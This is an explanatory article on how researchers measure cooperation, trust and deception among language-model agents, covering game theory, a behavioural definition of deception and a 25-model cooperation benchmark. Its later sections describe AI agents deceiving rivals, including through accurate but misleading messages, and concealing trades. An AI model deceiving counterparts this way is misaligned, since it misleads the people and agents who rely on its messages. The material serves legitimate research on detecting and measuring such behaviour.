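# Measuring cooperation, trust and deception among autonomous AI agents

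## What cooperation, trust and deception mean between AI agents

Research on cooperation among AI agents examines how they treat one another in mixed-motive settings, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Most of these agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and companies have begun to let them buy and negotiate. Perplexity's shopping assistant, for example, completes purchases for its users (Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). Measurement has not kept up. In April 2026, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found only two benchmarks that concerned multi-agent systems among the hundreds on popular leaderboards (*CoopEval*, 2026).

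Suppose two manufacturers each send a purchasing agent to find the same electronic component during a shortage, and each agent finds cheap suppliers that the other has missed. If the agents share nothing, each company saves $1,000. An agent that honestly shares its list saves the other company an extra $2,000 but costs its own company $1,000, because the two firms then compete for the same stock. Two honest agents therefore save their companies $2,000 each. If one agent accepts an honest list and gives a useless one in return, its company saves $3,000 and the other saves nothing.

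### How an experimenter puts an agent into a game

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts its behaviour to the feedback. A language-model agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, reads its answers, calls outside tools and keeps a record of what has happened. The model depends on this record because it retains nothing between calls.

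In a game experiment, the model receives everything as text. Affonso's prompts contain the rules, the history and a question. Under the rules, for example, both players might earn 3 points if both choose Option J and 1 point if both choose Option F, while a player who picks J against F gets 0 and the other gets 5. After six rounds, the history lists the moves so far, and the question is which option to choose in round seven. The harness reads the letter in the reply, calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the whole updated text again. Affonso labels the options with bare letters and shuffles them between trials, so the model cannot simply respond to the word "cooperate".

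Many of the "agents" in this literature are simpler than the word suggests. Van Duijn and colleagues note that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models following a script, without tools or added reasoning routines. A purchasing agent with a budget, an inbox and a month of correspondence is a different system, even if it runs on the same model.

### Three games

The two purchasing agents are playing a prisoner's dilemma. In thousands of dollars, with the row player's payoff first, their choices lead to these results:

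| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Here, an agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds a further condition: two cooperators must together earn more than a cooperator and a defector do. In this game the totals are 4 and 3. Without that condition, two players who met repeatedly could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

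The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the three-player version of Tewolde and colleagues, the payoffs work as if each player either kept 1 unit or put it into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the players. Each unit in the pot pays 0.5 to every player, including the contributor.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
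|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A player always ends with half a unit more by keeping its unit than by contributing it, but if all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units, and if all three keep theirs, each ends with 1. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a way that matters for measurement, because a player who sees only the size of the pot may not know who held back, and cannot punish one free-rider without also hurting a contributor.

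In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, two players move in turn. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes their design. Both players start with $10. The sender passes any part of this to an anonymous receiver, the experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender passes $5, the receiver holds $25. Both players end with $15 if the receiver gives back $10, but the sender is left with $5 if the receiver gives back nothing. A sender who expects a purely selfish receiver will therefore keep the $10. Berg and colleagues had each pair play once and hid each person's decision even from the experimenters. This removed reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to send money.

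Tewolde and colleagues also have a "trust game", but in theirs both players choose between two actions at the same time. The cooperation rate in that game is a different quantity from the average sum sent in Berg's version.

### The terms, and where they come apart

An agent cooperates when it gives something up and the group benefits as a result. Its cooperation rate is the share of its decisions that are cooperative. Trust is the willingness to rely on another agent at a risk to oneself, and trustworthiness is the tendency to repay that reliance, for example by keeping commitments. Researchers commonly measure trust by the amount a sender passes to a receiver, and trustworthiness by the proportion the receiver returns. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) treat both measures as first approximations in *The determinants of trust*.

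An agent can cooperate without trusting its partner. For example, a purchasing agent instructed always to share its supplier list will share it even with a partner it expects to cheat. Its cooperation rate is 100 percent, but that doesn't show what it expects. To find out, an experimenter has to ask the agent separately or give it a choice in which its expectations matter. Gächter and colleagues asked their human participants how likely the other person was to cooperate. The answers correlated with the participants' own choices at 0.48 among students and 0.41 among online workers. These correlations show a clear link, but some participants could still have cooperated while expecting the other person not to.

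An agent can also trust a partner that does not deserve it. If one purchasing agent pays a deposit towards a joint order and the other company's agent keeps the money, the first agent has trusted an untrustworthy partner. Similarly, in Berg's experiment, 12 of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent them more than $1 gave back a dollar or nothing, according to EconPort. A high trust score can therefore reflect either good judgement or gullibility, depending on whether the partner is trustworthy.

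Suspicion is checking another agent more than usual or holding back from relying on it. The buyer shows suspicion when it phones a supplier to confirm a price on its partner's list, but it may still cooperate fully once the price is confirmed. Checking takes time and sometimes money, so an agent that repeatedly checks an honest partner wastes some of what the two could have gained.

Deception is intentionally causing another agent to believe something that the deceiver does not believe is true. It does not require a false statement. For example, if a supplier quotes $9 a unit on Monday and withdraws the offer on Tuesday, an agent could write on Wednesday, "They quoted us $9 this week," hoping that its rival will waste a day on the lead. The message is accurate, so a test that compares messages with the facts would classify the agent as honest, while a test of what the rival came to believe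 would detect the deception. A test can also misclassify an honest mistake as deception. An agent that passes on the same quote without knowing it was withdrawn misinforms its partner but does not deceive it.

Commitment breaking means acting differently from what one publicly announced, whatever the motive, so it does not always involve deception. An agent may promise to order 500 units, intending to do so, and then order only 300 because its company cut the budget. If it never intended to order 500, it also deceived. The two cases can produce identical transcripts, particularly under cheap talk, where messages are free to send and not binding. Experimenters can control what they tell an agent, so they know what it had reason to believe, but they have to infer what it intended.

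### Capability, propensity and self-report

Capability is what an agent can do, while propensity is what it tends to do. An agent that never misleads a partner in a thousand games may be unable to deceive or just disinclined to, and the count alone doesn't distinguish these cases. One way to separate them is to instruct the agent to deceive and measure how often it succeeds, then remove the instruction and measure how often it tries. The results call for different responses because a low propensity can change with a new prompt or model version, while an inability gives somewhat firmer protection for as long as it lasts.

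A model can also have a benign skill without using it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. People usually settle into taking turns. GPT-4 could predict this alternating pattern when asked, but it kept choosing its own preferred option when it played. A test of understanding alone would have credited GPT-4 with a skill it didn't use with its partner. Affonso argues more generally that capability benchmarks do not show whether a model will cooperate.

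Self-report is another kind of evidence. In human research it is usually a survey question, such as whether most people can be trusted, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Kovacs and colleagues studied 7,236 people in six countries and asked this question in all of them except Luxembourg. The answers correlated with the amount sent in the trust game, even though participants made dozens of other decisions between the two. This gives the survey some validity for people. A language model's answer needs separate validation, because the model's training text probably included the question and the answer that people approve of. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same worry about psychological tests whose questions and solutions circulate widely online. The reasoning that many models write out before they choose is also self-report. It can suggest why an agent defected, but cooperation is still measured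 by the agent's choice.

Part of what looks like trust in a trust game is generosity. Kovacs and colleagues also had their participants play a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The amount people gave in that game, where they could expect nothing back, accounted for 13 percent of the variation in what they sent in the trust game, more than any other factor, including the return they expected. An experimenter who wants to credit a language model with trust needs to use the dictator game as a control too.

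### Axelrod's tournaments

The method for testing artificial players in these games is decades older than language models. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. Each program played every other, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. The winner, tit-for-tat, was among the simplest entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

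A small example with the payoffs above shows that a strategy's success depends on which other strategies it meets. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. When tit-for-tat plays a defector, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector gets 12. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match. Yet in a group of two tit-for-tat players and two defectors, where everyone meets everyone else once, each tit-for-tat player finishes with 38 points and each defector with 34. If a third defector replaces one of the tit-for-tat players, the remaining tit-for-tat player scores 27 and each defector scores 32.

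Researchers working with language models have kept most of this design. It is cheap to run, it records every move, and anyone can rerun it with new entrants. Affonso has each model play against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then always defects. Models also play copies of themselves (self-play) and different models (cross-play). The choice of opponent can determine the measured cooperation rate. A model that played tit-for-tat would cooperate 100 percent of the time in self-play but only 10 percent of the time over ten rounds against a constant defector, even though its strategy was the same.

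Axelrod could read an entrant's code and know its strategy exactly, but an experimenter testing a language model has to infer what rule might have produced its choices, which may differ on the next run.

### How people play

These scores are usually compared with human results, which vary with the payoffs, the participants and the date of the experiment. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37 percent. Gächter and colleagues tried eight sets of payoffs and found rates from 28 to 49 percent among students at the University of Nottingham, and from 40 to 64 percent among workers on an online platform. Cooperation rose most reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The version that paid 800, 500, 200 and 20 is the closest in proportion to the purchasing agents' game. In that version, 38 percent of the students cooperated,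 and 40 or 53 percent of the online workers, depending on whether they played all eight games or only one. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, found that cooperation in American experiments increased between 1956 and 2017.

According to Affonso, people contribute an average of 37.7 percent of what they hold in public goods games. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups and found that contributions go up when players can communicate, when groups stay together and when each contributed unit returns more. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* reports that giving climbs quickly as the return per unit goes from about 0.35 to 0.55 and hardly at all beyond 0.7. The three-player game has a return of 0.5, which is in the range where giving climbs quickly. Contributions fall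 when the game is repeated. In data that *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* reanalyses, average contributions fell from 6.53 tokens in the first of 27 periods to 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the last, so anyone comparing a model with "the human rate" has to specify the round.

In Berg's trust game, 30 of the 32 senders passed something on. Senders passed on an average of $5.16 out of $10 and lost about 50 cents each. When the experimenters showed a new group the first group's results, senders passed on almost the same amount, $5.36, but receivers gave back more, and the average sender gained $1.10. In later experiments, senders passed on about 50 percent on average and receivers returned about 37 percent, while Kovacs and colleagues found 60 and 34 percent in their six countries.

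The returned shares can't be compared directly, because researchers divide by different sums. Affonso describes the 37 percent as a share of the tripled transfer. Kovacs and colleagues divide by everything the receiver holds, including the original endowment. A receiver who starts with $10, gets $15 and gives back $5 has returned 33 percent by the first method and 20 percent by the second.

These figures all describe people who mostly believed they were playing with other people. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications involving more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent changes significantly when the counterpart is simulated. A baseline from human pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how much a person would entrust to an AI agent.

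## What game theory says a measure should capture

Human results are one benchmark for an agent's score, and game theory provides another: the choice a player would make if it cared only about its own payoff and reasoned without error. Comparing an agent with this player helps separate selfishness from caution and mistakes, all of which can lower a cooperation rate.

### Dominance and equilibrium

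One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the other players do. In the purchasing agents' game, defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it always earns 1 more. Tewolde and colleagues instruct their models to maximise their own points, so a model that cooperates in a single round of this game has most likely ignored the instruction or misunderstood the payoffs. Without the instruction, the model could be cooperating out of concern for its partner.

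In their version of the trust game, the investor's reason to defect (holding back) depends on a prediction about the receiver, which defection in the prisoner's dilemma does not require. If the receiver shares the proceeds, the investor earns 10 by investing more and 6 by holding back. If the receiver keeps everything, the investor earns 0 by investing more and 4 by holding back, so neither choice dominates. But the receiver always earns more by keeping everything (20 rather than 10, or 4 rather than 2), and an investor who works this out will hold back.

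A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, but other games have several. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give it these payoffs:

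| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. A player who hunts rabbits gives up a possible payoff of 9 for a safe 7 or 8, and gains nothing by letting down a partner who hunts stag. A test that counted hunting rabbits as defection would therefore misclassify caution as selfishness.

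### When repetition makes cooperation rational

Suppose the two purchasing agents may meet again, and after each round there is a probability d that another round follows. Both use grim trigger, so neither ever forgives a defection. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 points now, 2 more with probability d, another 2 with probability d², and so on:

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)

An agent that defects now gets 3 points at once and 1 point in every later round, because its partner never cooperates again:

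3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. At d = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, cooperating is worth 10 points and betraying 7. At d = 0.25, cooperating is worth 2.67 and betraying 3.33. Postponing the betrayal doesn't help, since the agent faces the same comparison in every round.

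The threshold depends on the payoffs. In general, d must be at least the gain from betrayal (here 3 − 2) divided by the difference between the payoffs for betraying a cooperator and for mutual defection (here 3 − 1). If the payoff for betrayal were 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.6.

It also matters whether the agents know which round is last. If both know that round ten is the last, defecting is the dominant strategy in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An experimenter who announces the number of rounds therefore gives the models a different problem from one who leaves the ending uncertain.

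The scoring has to match the ending the models were told to expect. Tewolde and colleagues tell the models that the game ends at random, but they always run 15 rounds and weight each round's payoff by the probability that play would have reached it. If the chance of another round is d = 0.8, the tenth round counts about 13 percent as much as the first. They warn against the unweighted average that some other researchers use, because it scores a different game from the one described to the models.

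### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues analyse four arrangements: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Under reputation, agents meet a new partner each round and see records of past play. A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. A contract makes payments between the players depend on their actions.

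Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* applies to all four arrangements. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and some other combination of actions would give every player more, the players can reach those higher payoffs in equilibrium under each arrangement, although repetition and reputation require a sufficiently high continuation probability. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that each strategy remains a best response from every point in the game onward, even points that play would not normally reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

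The purchasing agents' game shows how two of the arrangements work. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Once one agent has delegated, the other earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. Suppose instead that a contract makes each agent give the other 2 points whenever the other cooperates. An agent then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation becomes the dominant action.

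Reputation requires more information than a partner's own record. That record may show that the partner defected, but not whether it was cheating an honest agent or punishing a cheat. The strategy in the proof gives a bad mark only for cheating an honest agent, so an agent also has to see the histories of its partner's former partners.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements, which is an important limit of the theorem. If one purchasing agent always defects, the other earns 0 by cooperating in any round and 1 by defecting, however likely another round is. Two agents that defect throughout a long game may therefore have reasoned correctly but settled into the worse equilibrium. The theorem also gives no reason to expect one arrangement to work better than another, though the arrangements' effects differed widely in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

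### From moves to scores

The cooperation rate takes no account of what an agent's choices earned, so Tewolde and colleagues also report payoffs on a common scale:

rescaled payoff = (payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

The rescaled score is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. In the three-player public goods game, the average payoffs in those two cases are 1 and 1.5, so an average payoff of 1.2 becomes 0.4. Rescaling lets an experimenter average over games that pay in different units, but an individual agent's score can fall outside this range. A purchasing agent that exploits a cooperator earns 3, which becomes 2, and its victim gets −1, so a high individual score can come from exploitation.

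The cooperation rate and the rescaled payoff can also differ for a whole group. When one purchasing agent cooperates and the other defects, their cooperation rate is 50 percent and their average payoff of 1.5 rescales to 0.5, which matches. In the version by Gächter and colleagues that paid 800, 500, 200 and 20, the same choices give an average of 410, which rescales to 0.7, while the cooperation rate is still 50 percent.

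Neither number measures how an agent responds to its partner. For that, an experimenter calculates the agent's cooperation rate separately for rounds after the partner cooperated and rounds after it defected.

| Strategy | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

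Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, tit-for-tat and a strategy that tosses a coin each round both cooperate in about half of all rounds. They differ in how often they cooperate after each of the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects, while the coin-tosser cooperates about half the time in both cases. Tewolde and colleagues use such conditional rates and first-round choices to see whether models exploit, forgive or start by cooperating.

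Two copies of a cooperative model may never defect against each other, in which case their games would not show how the model responds to defection. Pairing the model with an opponent that defects on a schedule provides that data. If the opponent then returns to cooperation, the test also distinguishes tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperating in the next round, from grim trigger, which keeps defecting.

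### Why a score depends on the population

In a game where one player's gain is not simply another's loss, an agent's performance can't be measured independently of the other agents in the test, as the matches between tit-for-tat and agents that always defect showed. The table adds a strategy that always cooperates and gives average points per round in ten-round matches, including matches between each strategy and a copy of itself.

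| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.63 |
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| **Always defect** | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |

The constant defector comes first because it can exploit the unconditional cooperator. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces that cooperator, the defector's average falls to 1.13, while tit-for-tat stays at 1.63 and takes the lead.

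A simple average also gives equal weight to every entrant, including those that users would soon abandon. Replicator dynamics model a population in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. The variant that Tewolde and colleagues use multiplies each strategy's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff) at every step, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

Take a large population that is half tit-for-tat and half constant defectors. Tit-for-tat earns 2 against its own kind and 0.9 against defectors, an average of 1.45. Defectors earn 1.2 and 1, an average of 1.1. The calculation for one step is:

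- tit-for-tat: 0.5 × e^0.145 = 0.578
- defectors: 0.5 × e^0.11 = 0.558

Dividing each by their sum, 1.136, gives 50.9 percent tit-for-tat and 49.1 percent defectors. The next step starts from these shares, and tit-for-tat's lead keeps growing as its players meet each other more often. But if tit-for-tat starts at 10 percent of the population, it earns 1.01 against the defectors' 1.02 and dies out. The tipping point is a starting share of one ninth. The single-round game has no tipping point, because cooperators earn 1 point less than defectors whatever the shares are.

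Tewolde and colleagues start with a population containing equal shares of each model, run 1,000 steps, and report what each model would earn in the final population. Two nearly identical models would together start with double weight, so the researchers add a third measure, deviation ratings, whose rankings don't change when copies of a model are added.

### When a costless message can inform

Agents can usually talk before they act. Farrell and Rabin point out that even when talk has no direct effect on payoffs, it still affects them through what listeners do. If the speaker and the listener want the same thing, a misinformed listener makes a mistake that hurts both, so even a selfish speaker has no reason to lie.

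*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between parties whose interests only partly match. A 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version, which can be applied to a purchasing agent and its adviser. The adviser knows the right order size, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants exactly that size, and the adviser wants it to be larger by a known bias b. If the buyer believed exact figures, the adviser would add b to each one, so exact figures are not credible.

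A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the adviser wants an order that is b = 0.1 larger than the right size, and says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.5 − 2b = 0.3. The buyer orders the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the right size is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both orders. If the right size is smaller, the adviser prefers to say "low", because "high" would lead to an order further from the one it wants. As b grows, the dividing line moves down, and once b reaches 0.25 no message carries any information. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always divide the possibilities into ranges like this. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, repaired errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

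A vague adviser may therefore be giving the most precise information its partner could believe, and an honesty score that rewarded precision would penalise it for being vague.

Promises raise a further problem because the speaker controls whether they come true. Farrell and Rabin use two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together. "I will share my supplier list" fails both in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker wants the other agent to share whether or not the promise is true, and does better by withholding its own list.

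"I will hunt stag" passes only the second test. A hunter who expects to be believed wants to hunt stag, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants its partner to hunt stag, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise is worthless. Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help in practice, and note that people lie less than theory predicts. When d is at least 1/2, a promise to use grim trigger also passes only the second test, because it is worth keeping if believed but a player who plans to cheat would make it too.

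There is also always an equilibrium in which speakers babble and listeners ignore them. To measure whether talk matters, an experimenter has to check whether the listener's choice changes with the message. The experimenter also has to consider the game when interpreting the rate of broken promises, because theory predicts many in a prisoner's dilemma and few when friends choose a restaurant. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's rate varies greatly from game to game.

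### A formal definition of deception

The traditional definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", has drawn criticism for including honest mistakes, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a stricter one for causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and players' decisions lead to payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

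1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

The definition describes belief and intention only in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. It intends an outcome if some other action would serve it just as well were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

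Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a bluff. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat, and an enemy who sees its choice wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it retreats.

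A weak army that defends meets all three conditions. The enemy holds off, as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. The army does not believe that it is strong. To test intention, suppose that the enemy will hold off whatever the army does. The weak army then earns 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would retreat. Its reason for defending was therefore to prevent the attack.

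The purchasing agent that unknowingly passes on the withdrawn $9 quote fails the third condition, because it shares its partner's false belief. An experimenter can check this by rerunning the case with the withdrawal notice in the agent's inbox. If the agent then withholds the quote or adds a warning, it believed the quote the first time. If it sends the same message either way, it does not count as believing the quote, and whether it deceived depends on its intention.

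When the agent knows about the withdrawal and mentions the quote to mislead its rival, the proposition to test is that the offer still stands. The rival believes this and the agent doesn't. The agent would also have no reason to write if the rival were certain to waste a day on the lead anyway. The message therefore counts as deception even though it is accurate. This matters for measurement because Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that their agents misled others mostly through vague statements and rarely through outright falsehoods.

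The result would be different if the agent's company required it to report every quote. The agent would then send the message whatever the rival did, and the wasted day would be a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. Bob knew that the car would burn, but he did not intend it, because he would still have burned down the garage if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

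A failed lie is not deception under this definition either, because the target never forms the false belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, defines deception by language models as a deliberate attempt. An experimenter should count attempts and successes separately, since the success rate depends partly on how gullible the target is.

### Whether behaviour can reveal intention

A common objection is that nobody can infer a language model's intention from its output. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and conceals the trade. The transcript then looks deceptive, even though the machine didn't conceal the trade in order to affect the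 user.

Asking a model whether it intended to deceive does not settle whether it did. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model secretly "chooses" a number and reveals it later. If the model runs without randomness until the final question, it reaches that question in the same state in every game, but random sampling of the answer can still produce different numbers. The model therefore had not settled on any of those numbers before the question. A written plan to deceive is better evidence than a later explanation because it comes before the act, but it is still generated text. Shi and colleagues therefore call what they find in such plans self-reported premeditation.

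Belief poses a similar difficulty. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that a deceiver must privately hold an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else, and that researchers should be wary of the word "deception" where they cannot establish both. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

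The functional reply is that intention, for this purpose, is a pattern in what an agent would do under different conditions, which experiments can reveal. Ward and colleagues offer their definition as a behavioural test of this kind. The coin machine fails it because its reports would stay the same if the user were certain to be misled anyway. For the trading case, Shkolnikov proposes a similar test that compares false denials of a trade that happened with false admissions of one that did not. Only the denial protects a gain, so a model that favours the false denial but not the false admission is responding to the advantage of misleading. In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour without this mechanism, but also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

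Deception can therefore be measured, though a single transcript will rarely be enough. The experimenter needs matched runs that differ only in whether misleading the target would help. Even then, telling a model that its rival will ignore the message changes the prompt, and the new wording may itself alter the model's behaviour. Ward and colleagues also prove that their behavioural test matches intention in the fuller sense only for agents that adapt optimally to changed circumstances, which a language model may not do. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible case in their small games, but they expect this to become impractical in larger ones.

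Passing the test also does not show where the aim came from. A purchasing agent may mislead its rival because its company prompted it to win by any means. The rival loses the same day wherever the aim came from, but in this case the score describes the model and the prompt together. The same model may behave honestly for another company.

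## Experiments in which agents only choose

The simplest experiments avoid most of these difficulties by giving the agents no way to send messages, so the experimenter only has to count cooperative choices. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2023), Elif Akata and co-authors had GPT-4 play repeated games with two players and two actions. According to *The Memory Curse* (2026), by Liu, Li and colleagues, Akata's models could cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later researchers kept the format, and newer models show the same lack of forgiveness.

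### Twenty-five models and ten dilemmas

Affonso used Akata's prompt format to test 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, at a total cost of $1,950. Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four of these are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt states the number of rounds. A model's cooperation rate is averaged over these ten games and all its opponents.

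The rates range from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where their scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. The table gives percentages for seven of the 25 models.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
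| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The overall rate covers more than prisoner's dilemmas, although Affonso labels it a prisoner's dilemma rate in places. It also includes games in which constant cooperation isn't the best joint result. In the harshest of the four prisoner's dilemmas, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 7 and the victim gets nothing. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each per round, with a cooperation rate of 50 percent.

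Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling among OpenAI's small models and rising in Google's Flash line. OpenAI's rates were 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini), 38.5 (GPT-4.1 Mini), 15.1 (GPT-4.1 Nano), 6.3 (GPT-5 Mini) and 1.5 (GPT-5 Nano). Google's were 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0), 28.5 (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8 (Gemini 3). Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso reports a 33-fold decline for OpenAI, but that figure compares a Mini model (GPT-4o Mini) with a Nano (GPT-5 Nano).

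The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-5.3 (23.0 percent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. A company that replaces one version of a model with another should therefore expect the cooperation rate to change, but it can't predict from the developer alone whether the rate will rise or fall.

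### How much of the rate comes from the opponents

Affonso used two designs. In the first, sixteen mostly cheap models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed programs, five times per combination. In the second, the nine frontier models played only the fixed programs, once per combination. The frontier models' rates are therefore based on only 56 to 90 cooperation games each, compared with 262 to 616 for the cheaper models. The 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 26 to 46 percent.

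Affonso's trial counts also disagree. Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the larger design and about 3,300 for the smaller, but a total of 51,906. The counts listed for each model add up to that total (47,969 and 3,937), so the figures for the two designs may be the numbers of trials Affonso planned to run.

The choice of opponents affects the results more. Anthropic's cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated 39.8 percent of the time, 32 points less than Opus 4.6, and Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with a model's capacity. But the two models faced different partners. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50 percent. Haiku cooperates 68.5 percent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 percent after defection, so with Opus's mix of partners it would reach about

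0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 percent

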